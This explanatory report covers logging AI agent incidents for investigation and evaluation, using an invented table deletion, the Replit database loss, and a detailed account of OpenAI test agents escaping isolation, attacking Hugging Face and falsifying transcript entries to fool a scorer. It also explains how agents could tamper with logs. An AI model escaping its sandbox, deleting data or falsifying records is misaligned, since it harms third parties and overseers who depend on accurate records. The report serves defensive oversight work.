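# Recording AI agent incidents in tamper-resistant logs for later evaluation

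## Why agent incidents are recorded, and what a record is for

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox, to take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot gives advice that a person must then act on, whereas an agent can edit a file, send a payment or change a booking itself. Much of an agent's value comes from nobody having to watch each step, so when a step goes wrong, people tend to find out afterwards and have to work out what happened from whatever the software recorded.

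At best, it kept a transcript, an ordered record of one agent run that includes the inputs the model received, its written reasoning where the developer makes that available, and the tool calls and their results.

In an invented case, a small mail-order company asks an agent to "tidy up the customer database" and gives it an administrator's credentials. The agent lists forty tables and finds that one, `orders_archive`, has had no queries for ninety days. It writes in its reasoning that the table looks unused, then issues the command to delete it. The database returns a success message, and the agent closes the job with a short report that it tidied the database and removed one unused table. Three weeks later, the company's accountant starts the annual tax return, which draws on `orders_archive`, and finds that the table is gone.

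That deletion is an incident, meaning an event in which an agent caused harm or broke a limit it was given. Deleting an empty table would also have been an incident if the company had told the agent to delete nothing. If the agent's account had not had permission to delete tables, the command would have failed and the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, but they found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could. Two published incident counts may therefore cover different kinds of events.

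Real incidents have been similar to the invented one. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of an approval system for the company's coding agent, describes a user asking an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

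After an event like this, somebody has to decide whether the agent may keep deleting things without asking. This is an autonomy decision, which sets how much an agent may do without human approval, either for one action or for a whole deployment. Requiring approval every time is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts and, according to Anthropic, stop paying close attention as they see more prompts. Loosening the requirement calls for evidence about how the agent behaves when mistakes could have serious consequences. One source is a corpus, a collection of records selected, labelled and kept so that others can test later systems or decisions against it.

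### The argument for a corpus

Agent incidents are worth recording partly because serious ones are rare, and a developer who waits for them to turn up in ordinary testing will see very few. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, for other incidents and found none as severe. An automated filter passed only 9.2 million of those transcripts to a model for closer reading, so the search could have missed something.

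Developers can test for made-up failures instead of recorded ones, and they constantly do, but people are not very good at guessing which failures will happen. Anthropic had not anticipated its four incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet and that had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts 199 reported agent incidents by the kind of evidence behind them. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 88 involved an adversary, most often one who planted instructions in text that the agent would read. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard. Some of this gap exists because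 security researchers look for attacks. But a test set built only from their demonstrations would have contained almost no incidents like the loss of `orders_archive`.

A recorded incident supplies details that nobody would have thought to script. In the invented case, these are the vague word "tidy", a usage statistic that misleads because accountants work to a yearly cycle, and credentials far broader than the job needed. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, a software project's tests share a database with the live site. An agent that fixes an unrelated bug and then runs the tests to check its work, as any careful programmer would, deletes 1,206 production records.

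The last step is to reuse the record. If the company has kept the situation as it stood just before the delete command, it can give that situation to a newer model and see whether the model deletes the table, asks first or leaves it alone. It can also check whether an approval rule lets the command through in the same situation. Developers already work this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes that model's testing, lists an evaluation of destructive behaviour that re-runs the model from points in stored Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic also built a simulation of the most worrying of its security incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two later models did so in roughly 30%.

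Test cases for approval rules are scarcer. Anthropic graded its automated approver on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and the approver let 17% of them through, or about nine. A handful of new cases could noticeably change that rate. A collection of such incidents is valuable because they are rare. Anthropic explains that its set is small because each entry requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

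### Three conditions

The argument works only if the record is true and complete enough for its use, and the past case resembles the upcoming decision. Each condition fails often enough in practice to need checking.

Truth is the least safe to assume where the record is a public report. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find, they had to correct 76, usually on a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more conflicted with their sources. One of these was a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, where the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. The agent's account of itself is no substitute, since the Replit agent, among others, misreported what it had done. (The invented agent's "one unused table removed" is a mild version of the same problem.)

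A transcript is more reliable about actions, provided nobody has altered it, but it can still mislead about reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as their written reasoning repeatedly claimed. By September Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own words. The transcripts had been accurate throughout, but the investigators were now willing to infer less from them.

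How complete a record must be depends on what someone wants to do with it. Eleven of the replications that Wang and colleagues attempted needed a product detail that the incident report had left out. In four cases, the missing detail was that the product automatically loaded an image from the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker without a click. Once the researchers restored the missing details, 8 of the 11 replications produced the reported harm. The researchers could not fill other gaps from outside. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the researchers could rebuild the agents' coordination but not their escape.

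A collection of records can be incomplete even when each record is sound. Anthropic's first search, over about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and one of the four incidents occurred in that group.

Resemblance is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns a decision nobody has made yet. The evidence is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' replications, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in control versions that lacked only the hazard, so old incidents are clearly still useful for testing current agents. But in 23 of the 108 replications, only older or weaker models caused harm, and none of the five current models did. Passing those 23 shows little about a new agent, since its competitors pass them too.

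A model may also behave differently in a reconstruction than it would in the real world. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the 30% figure applies to real systems.

### What an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest general account of what information investigators should have. It borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields the idea that an accident has a chain of causes, and it sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are choices about the agent's training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, excessive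 access or a web page with hostile text. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The paper uses the term "cognitive errors" to generate hypotheses and does not claim that agents think as people do.

The lost table could have a cause in each group. The standing instructions may have encouraged thoroughness and included nothing about irreversible commands. The company gave a vague order along with an administrator's credentials. The agent misunderstood "no query in ninety days" to mean "unused". Each explanation suggests a different repair, and the company cannot determine which one to make from the missing table alone.

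To distinguish between such explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs (the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component), system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Tool information is easy to neglect, but a transcript may show the delete command and the success message without showing the state of the database before and after, or how the agent got its credentials. Investigators may also need to re-run the incident, which requires the same model version and software environment. Because much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, exact versions and basic facts about the tools, while developers keep the complete logs and release them to investigators on request.

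Their example of what happens otherwise is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories do not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or recognised them and complied anyway. Public incident databases have the same weakness, since they draw on news stories and voluntary submissions. For example, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 487 agent-related records to supporting evidence, but is intended for retrieving cases and checking what evaluations cover, not for estimating how often agents fail.

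Governance frameworks for agents use the word auditability to cover several of these demands. An agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Reconstruction requires logs of inputs, tool calls, parameters and outcomes, and also of how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its choices. Verification also requires grounds for trusting that nobody has changed the log since it was written, which specifying the log's contents cannot provide. The agent's developer builds the logging, and the organisation that deploys the agent configures and protects it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer has to keep their separate logs coherent.

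### Four purposes

What makes a record good depends on its purpose. The mail-order company might keep its record to find the fault, settle who was responsible, meet a legal duty, or grade later decisions.

An engineer looking for the fault wants everything the agent saw and wrote, including the wording of the usage statistic, and has little interest in whose name is on the account. Someone assigning responsibility needs to know who issued the administrator's credentials, who gave the order, and whether anyone approved the deletion. A record used for this purpose also needs stronger protection, since the people best placed to edit it may be the ones it embarrasses.

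Learning and accountability can work against each other. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, found that systems serving both are rare, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation dealt with this by handing its voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. If a company uses the same file for engineering reviews and discipline, the entries will probably be less candid.

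When the law requires an incident record, it also sets what the record must contain. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. A record can satisfy such a mandate and still have far too little detail to explain why, for example, an agent deleted a database table.

To grade later decisions, evaluators need a record of the situation before the deletion, in a form that software can load. It should include what the agent could see then and nothing learned afterwards. Evaluators also need a judgement about what the right decision would have been. Real names matter little and can often be removed. Evaluators also need records of ordinary work in which nothing went wrong, because a rule that blocks every command would catch every recorded deletion and still be useless. For this reason, Anthropic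 also ran its approver on 10,000 routine tool calls and found that it wrongly stopped 0.4% of them.

Records also serve people outside the company. A customer whose order history disappeared has no use for a full transcript, and should not see any other customers' data it contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that such a person may need to know only what action affected them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to have it corrected. The paper proposes a separate view for each kind of reader, all tied to the same source record and the same identifier for the action. That seems more workable than writing one document for everybody.

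Saving the table would have required enforcement rather than a record. Enforcement means a mechanism that can refuse, delay or stop an action before it takes effect. A database that rejects the delete command enforces a limit, while a log only describes the deletion, however accurately. The same software may do both jobs, which makes them easy to confuse. Published descriptions of agent systems cover recording much more fully than enforcement. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and technical documents and found traces of the agent's actions clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. They chose the documents for their technical detail and looked only at what was public, so companies may well have controls that their public documents do not describe.

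## What investigators could and could not establish after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research model trained to be highly persistent, which it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on those looked for other ways to pass. They used a shared repository, which OpenAI provided for installing software packages, to reach the internet and leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and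 July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI recognised its part on July 20.

Two investigations followed. Hugging Face's started from what the attackers had done to it. The other, by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, started from the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the source of the two counts of agents above. It also states the limits of its evidence more openly than most reports do.

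### The view from Hugging Face

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face ran AI analysis agents over a log of the attackers' actions, with more than 17,000 recorded events, to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process real attack commands, as their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

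Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779 on July 9, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 over the next four days. The peak on July 11 matches the peak in the agents' own transcripts and messages, which gives some reassurance about both sets of records.

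A log of this kind is good at establishing what happened to the victim, including details that a list of the damage would omit. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive command the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud services used a setting that makes the service simulate the action instead of performing it.

The log provided much less evidence of who had carried out the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model had driven it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and had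 also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package repository. The companies could connect their findings because both sets contained the same identifiers.

The two investigations also reached different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face, in the summary Schneier quotes, describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They thought this was because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Only three to six appear to have considered alerting a human, and none did.

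The transcripts are better evidence of motive than server logs, which record commands but not the reasons for them. However, the transcripts are not conclusive, as Anthropic found when it relied on its own models' written reasoning.

### What OpenAI provided, and on what terms

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether this was one incident among many. The investigators could request data and interview staff, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

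The investigators also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from re-running the incident, which Ezell and colleagues list among the things an investigator may need to do.

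OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their claims, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting.

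On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in all. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities used.

The investigators checked how much of the activity this set covered by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated from this that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

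For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It provided the transcripts of the two models' ExploitGym runs between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the location of the message board. These 1,196 transcripts and the first set came to about 1,300, allowing for overlap.

The larger set of transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some transcripts contained false entries. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was usually the name of a single agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. A search for the known steps of an attack will mostly return what investigators already know about it. A report based on the 285 transcripts alone would have been plausible but would have left out one of the main coordinators.

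The simpler rule has a blind spot too. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever mentioning the board would not match it.

### When things happened, and how much is missing

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. The gap matters because much of the account depends on the order of events, such as which agent found a technique first and whether others copied it or found it independently.

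The investigators estimated substitute timestamps from the moments when an agent saw the real time during its work, for instance when it asked the computer for the date. The method spaces the entries between two such moments evenly. Suppose an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, twenty entries later. The method puts the fifth entry at 14:02:30, even if the first entry was a command that ran for eight minutes.

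They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The trials overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so each hidden one usually had another close by.

A fairer check used 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved on request. The method's estimates were within seconds for the ten moments when the agent had seen a clock, and within a few minutes for the ten actions in between. Twenty is a small sample from more than a thousand long transcripts, and the investigators accept that some estimates may be off by hours, especially near the start or end of a run. One event seemed to happen before the message board that supposedly inspired it. The investigators think this was probably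 an error in the timing or labelling, but could not be sure.

To make their final estimate of how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew a new random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted between July 7 and July 13, excluding file transfers. An AI analysis agent then searched all the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message, and found it for 93 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the investigators' summary that they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board is reasonable but less precise than it sounds.

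The search probably identified the author of six more messages without finding the action, and it failed completely on one. (The rows of the appendix's table add up to 101, not 100.) From this, the investigators believe the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but a result of 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%.

The reasons for the missing part are fairly clear. The software container in which an agent worked was occasionally reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts stop early. In three cases, the message appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the transcript ended.

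The investigators estimated the loss from resets at 3% to 4% of activity. Their calculation gave 7.5%, but they considered that too high. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment as intellectual property, so readers cannot check it, although the message tracing is consistent with the lower figure.

The tracing also starts only from messages that survived on the board, a limit that a larger sample would not remove. If a message had disappeared from the board and the matching part of its author's transcript had also been lost, nobody would have known to look for it.

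The investigators could not be sure that their copy of the board was complete and unaltered. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million belonged to the agents' conversation. Most of these were fragments, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete entries. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier in the month but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most power to do so.

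### The dispute over altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or a little over 7%. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set one up. All the false entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They found no case of an agent rewriting what a transcript already contained, though many agents wanted to. The figure of 96 is a minimum because the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and subtle falsifications would be harder to spot.

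OpenAI's report, published the same day, gives a different impression. It mentions attempts to tamper with outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

OpenAI's claim is false if its monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators. It could be true if the monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI was describing attempts in other runs, since the passage does not specify which runs it covers. OpenAI may also have meant only that no agent changed an entry after the fact, which would agree with what the investigators found. The part about graders is easier to accept because, as the investigators understand it, no grader in this test read the transcripts.

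Neither report settles the matter. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI received their revised draft on August 19 and returned comments twice before both reports came out on August 26, so it had time to explain the difference. Whatever OpenAI meant, it would be a mistake to read its sentence as an assurance that the agents left the records intact.

Neither report gives outsiders a way to prove that the set of transcripts is complete, that nobody changed an entry later, or that the commands in the transcripts are the ones that ran. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. The lack of proof is not evidence that OpenAI edited anything. But to judge whether the central evidence is intact, outsiders must rely on the word of the company under investigation and on what three people noticed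 in six days.

The agents had taken a little more care with their own messages. By the end of July 13, the board held 429 signed messages, and 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures.

### Reading a thousand transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to raise the limit on their use of the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

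GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by their own analysis agents, but they could not rule it out, particularly because reading about agents colluding might have given the analysis agents the idea. They did catch more ordinary errors, such as one agent leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and another reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

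A subtler problem was that the analysis agents were sympathetic to the agents in the attack. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

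Findings that depend on a model to identify relevant passages are weaker than those the investigators could check directly. The investigators could check a traced message against the transcript and compare their time estimates with exact times. But the count of 700 attackers and the finding that almost no agents thought of alerting a human both came from passages labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, with people checking a selection. The investigators expect that errors remain. They also say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help, which seems right. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion about its own log.

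### What better logging would have changed

Some of these gaps come from how OpenAI recorded its agents, and better logging would have closed or narrowed them:

- **Times of single actions.** The software that runs an agent's commands could have written the time next to each one. This is cheap, and it would have made the whole reconstruction unnecessary.
- **Activity lost to resets and early cut-offs.** A log stored outside the container would have survived a reset, and could have recorded the reset as an event.
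- **Why runs ended.** A large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment early on July 12, including the attack's main coordinators, and the investigators never found out why. An entry giving the cause of each shutdown would probably have answered this.
- **Falsified entries.** A second record of the commands that actually ran, made where the agents could not reach it, would have exposed the false ones by comparison. It would have had to be well out of reach, because these agents took control of several systems that OpenAI had believed secure.
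- **Possible deletions from the message board.** Regular copies to a store under separate control, with signatures or a hash chain to reveal later changes, would have limited the doubt to the short interval between copies.
- **Missing transcripts.** A complete index of runs would have let the investigators see at once that 285 was a small part of the whole.

Other gaps would have remained even with perfect logs:

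- **Conversations in unexpected places.** Agents also exchanged files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. Network logs might have shown the traffic, but somebody would still have had to recognise it as conversation.
- **Motive.** Written reasoning can mislead however well a log preserves it.
- **What the agents would have done in other circumstances.** Answering this takes experiments on the model, which was locked away.
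- **The amount of reading.** Fuller logs would have given the investigators more material to hand over to the same unreliable analysts.
- **Access and redaction.** OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and decided what the public could read. Better records would have made its choices easier to check, but the choices would still have been OpenAI's.

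## Choosing what to record and where to record it

Whoever sets up an agent decides what its log will contain, usually before anything has gone wrong. They choose which fields each entry has, where in the software the recorder sits, when it writes, and whether it covers every action or only suspicious ones.

There is no agreed standard for what to record or where to record it, but two proposals from 2026 are detailed enough to work from. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a general log format for agents. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) specifies a record of a single action, called a capsule. (SCITT is a framework for registering signed statements in a log that only accepts additions.) Both are individual proposals in the form of Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops internet standards but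 has endorsed neither proposal.

The drafts also change quickly. Sharif's second version, from August 2026, added a mandatory field, and Mih's draft had reached version 06 by November. Software that follows Mih's August version can still check records in an older format, but the November version no longer supports that format. A company that adopts a draft should therefore keep the software that checks its old records. Mih has filed intellectual property disclosures, which are worth reading before building on the format.

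### What goes into a record

An action record should identify the agent, the run, the organisation responsible and the person who gave the order. It should also give the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, since a change to either can change what the agent does. Sharif makes twelve fields mandatory, including the version of the agent's software, but leaves the model's name optional. A company that switched models without changing its own code could therefore produce valid records that do not show which model took a given action. Mih divides the log into epochs, periods in which the model, policies and software stay the same, and recommends a separate entry whenever a new epoch begins.

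The largest field is the context, meaning everything the model received before it chose the action, not just the user's request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines agents whose software assembles an opening prompt from standing instructions, stored memories, tool descriptions and the session history. The software then adds each model output and tool result to a list, which it sends back to the model at every step. When the list gets too long, the software may replace it with a summary. A recorder that kept only the original messages would then preserve text that the model no longer had. The recorder should store the list as the software sent it, and it can save space by storing each message once and noting which messages went into each step.

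The record should also include the model's written reasoning where the developer provides it, although that reasoning may misstate why the model acted. Sharif's format has optional fields for a confidence score and the agent's assessment of the risk. An agent that believed `orders_archive` was an unused table would presumably have rated deleting it as safe.

The log entry for a tool call should include the exact arguments, because "deleted a table" does not identify the table. It should also include the tool's version. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious add-on can replace a trusted tool with a different program, and the agent will call the replacement as if nothing had changed.

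The record needs the permissions in force and, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, how the agent obtained them. Sharif's mandatory "trust level", from L0 to L4, describes only how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified. A system may refuse an action because that level is too low, but the level alone does not show which tables the agent may delete. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, adds that an agent's authorisation can change during a run, as people approve requests and other agents take over parts of the job. Recording permissions only at the start of a session is therefore not enough.

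The recorded result of an action should include the tool's full reply and, if the action changes something, the state before and after. The record also needs the time of each action, which the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to estimate.

Mih's format has a human-approval flag that may be true only when a person acted, never when a rule approved the action automatically. The flag is useful but doesn't record what the person knew. Someone who read the full delete command approved something different from someone who read "Allow database access?", so the record should include the text of the approval request.

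### What a replay cannot do without

To replay a recorded decision with another agent or approver, evaluators need the full text of the context, the definitions of the available tools and the permission in force. To test an approver, they also need the proposed action with its arguments. If the replay continues past the decision, they also need enough of the database's state to answer further commands.

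The original model's settings matter less for a replay, which uses a different model, than for re-running the incident itself. For a re-run, Ezell and colleagues also ask for the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) and the random seed.

Neither draft puts most of this material in the record. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, 64 characters long in this format whatever the length of the original. If the company still has the text that the agent received, anyone can compute its hash again, and a match shows that this is the text the recorder fingerprinted. But nobody can recover the list of forty tables or the misleading usage statistic from the hash, so the hash alone gives a new model nothing to read. Mih also keeps reasoning and raw tool data out of the capsule and stores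 only their hashes.

The drafts do this mainly for privacy, although hashes of short values protect less than they appear to. Someone who knew the forty table names could compute the hashes of forty delete commands and see which one matched. Mih warns about this kind of guessing.

Sharif lets companies keep raw data for debugging in a separate system, linked to the log by each record's identifier. A company that wants to build a corpus needs that second system. The hashes in the log can later show whether anyone has altered the raw text, but only if the company kept it.

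### Where to put the recorder

The capture point is the place in the software where the recorder makes the record. It determines what information is available and how easily the agent could interfere.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Context, reasoning, intended actions | Whether the commands ran as reported | Yes, directly |
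| The surrounding software, which calls the model and passes on its requests | Context, reasoning, requested tool calls, replies | What a tool does internally | Often, if the agent's tools can write to the same files |
| The tool executor, which carries out the commands | The exact command, its arguments and the reply | Reasoning, unless the surrounding software passes it on; actions inside a script | Less easily, if it runs under a separate account |
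| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The purpose of an action, encrypted content, events on other machines | Usually only with administrator rights on that machine |
| The network gateway, which outside traffic must pass through | Requests to outside services; the full context, if the model runs remotely | Local actions, traffic by other routes, content it cannot decrypt | Least easily, if it runs on a separate machine |

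Moving the recorder out of the agent's process helps only a little if the agent's tools can still change the log. Pirch and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied write to a simple log file that add-ons or tools can overwrite. They attacked four agents through the agents' messaging channels, mostly with the recommended settings, and tampered with the logs of OpenClaw and of IronClaw and NemoClaw, which both emphasize security. Their attacks failed only on Nanobot, which they ran with its optional sandbox switched on. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how reliably an attacker could use it.

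The tool executor is usually the best place for the main record, because it handles the actual command and the actual reply. But a command that looks harmless can have large effects that the executor may not record. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, the agent ran a project's tests, and the tests deleted the production records. An executor would have recorded the command to run the tests but not the deletion.

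A recorder in the operating system can detect when a script deletes local files, whichever program runs the script. Pirch and colleagues used one to check whether their attacks had worked, because an agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. Their recorder used eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs in the operating system's core.

Their monitor attached to a single process, so it could miss any child processes. It could also miss tools running in Docker containers, because a separate background service starts those. The researchers added filters for both cases and then found the coverage complete in their tests. Even so, such a monitor on the agent's machine would show little about `orders_archive`. It would record that a program sent data to the database server, but if the connection was encrypted, it would not record that the data was a delete command.

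A network gateway can capture the full context if it handles the traffic between the agent and a remote model. It captures nothing from a command that sends no traffic off the machine, and agents may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did through the package repository.

Sharif accepts self-recording for agents at the two lowest trust levels and recommends an independent recorder for the rest, arguing that a separate component has "no incentive to omit or alter records". This is a fair point about the agent but less convincing about the operator, who often runs the gateway too and may be embarrassed by what it records. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), also an individual draft, has the same limit. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge them, but an operator that runs the platform still could.

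Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, joined by shared identifiers. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent, and without linked records the user cannot tell which agent was at fault.

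In the invented case, the outside service is the database, which can log the commands it executes. That log would include deletions made by a test script, and any mismatch with the executor's record would be a reason to investigate. But the company gave its agent an administrator's credentials, so the agent might have been able to edit the database's log as well. It would be better to send that log somewhere the agent's credentials do not work, and to put the same action identifier in every record.

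### Before the action, after it, or both

A recorder that writes only after an action will miss any action that crashes the software before it can be recorded. Its records also cannot show that anyone checked an action beforehand. The first version of Sharif's draft allowed recording only after the action. People who had implemented the draft pointed out the problem, and the second version requires each record to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. It also requires an entry marking the gap after a crash.

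A recorder that writes only beforehand captures what the agent was about to do, but not what happened. Sharif therefore expects two linked records in systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. This applies whenever an agent changes something outside itself, moves money or hands work to another agent. (Whether to hold an action back when the first record cannot be written is a question of enforcement.)

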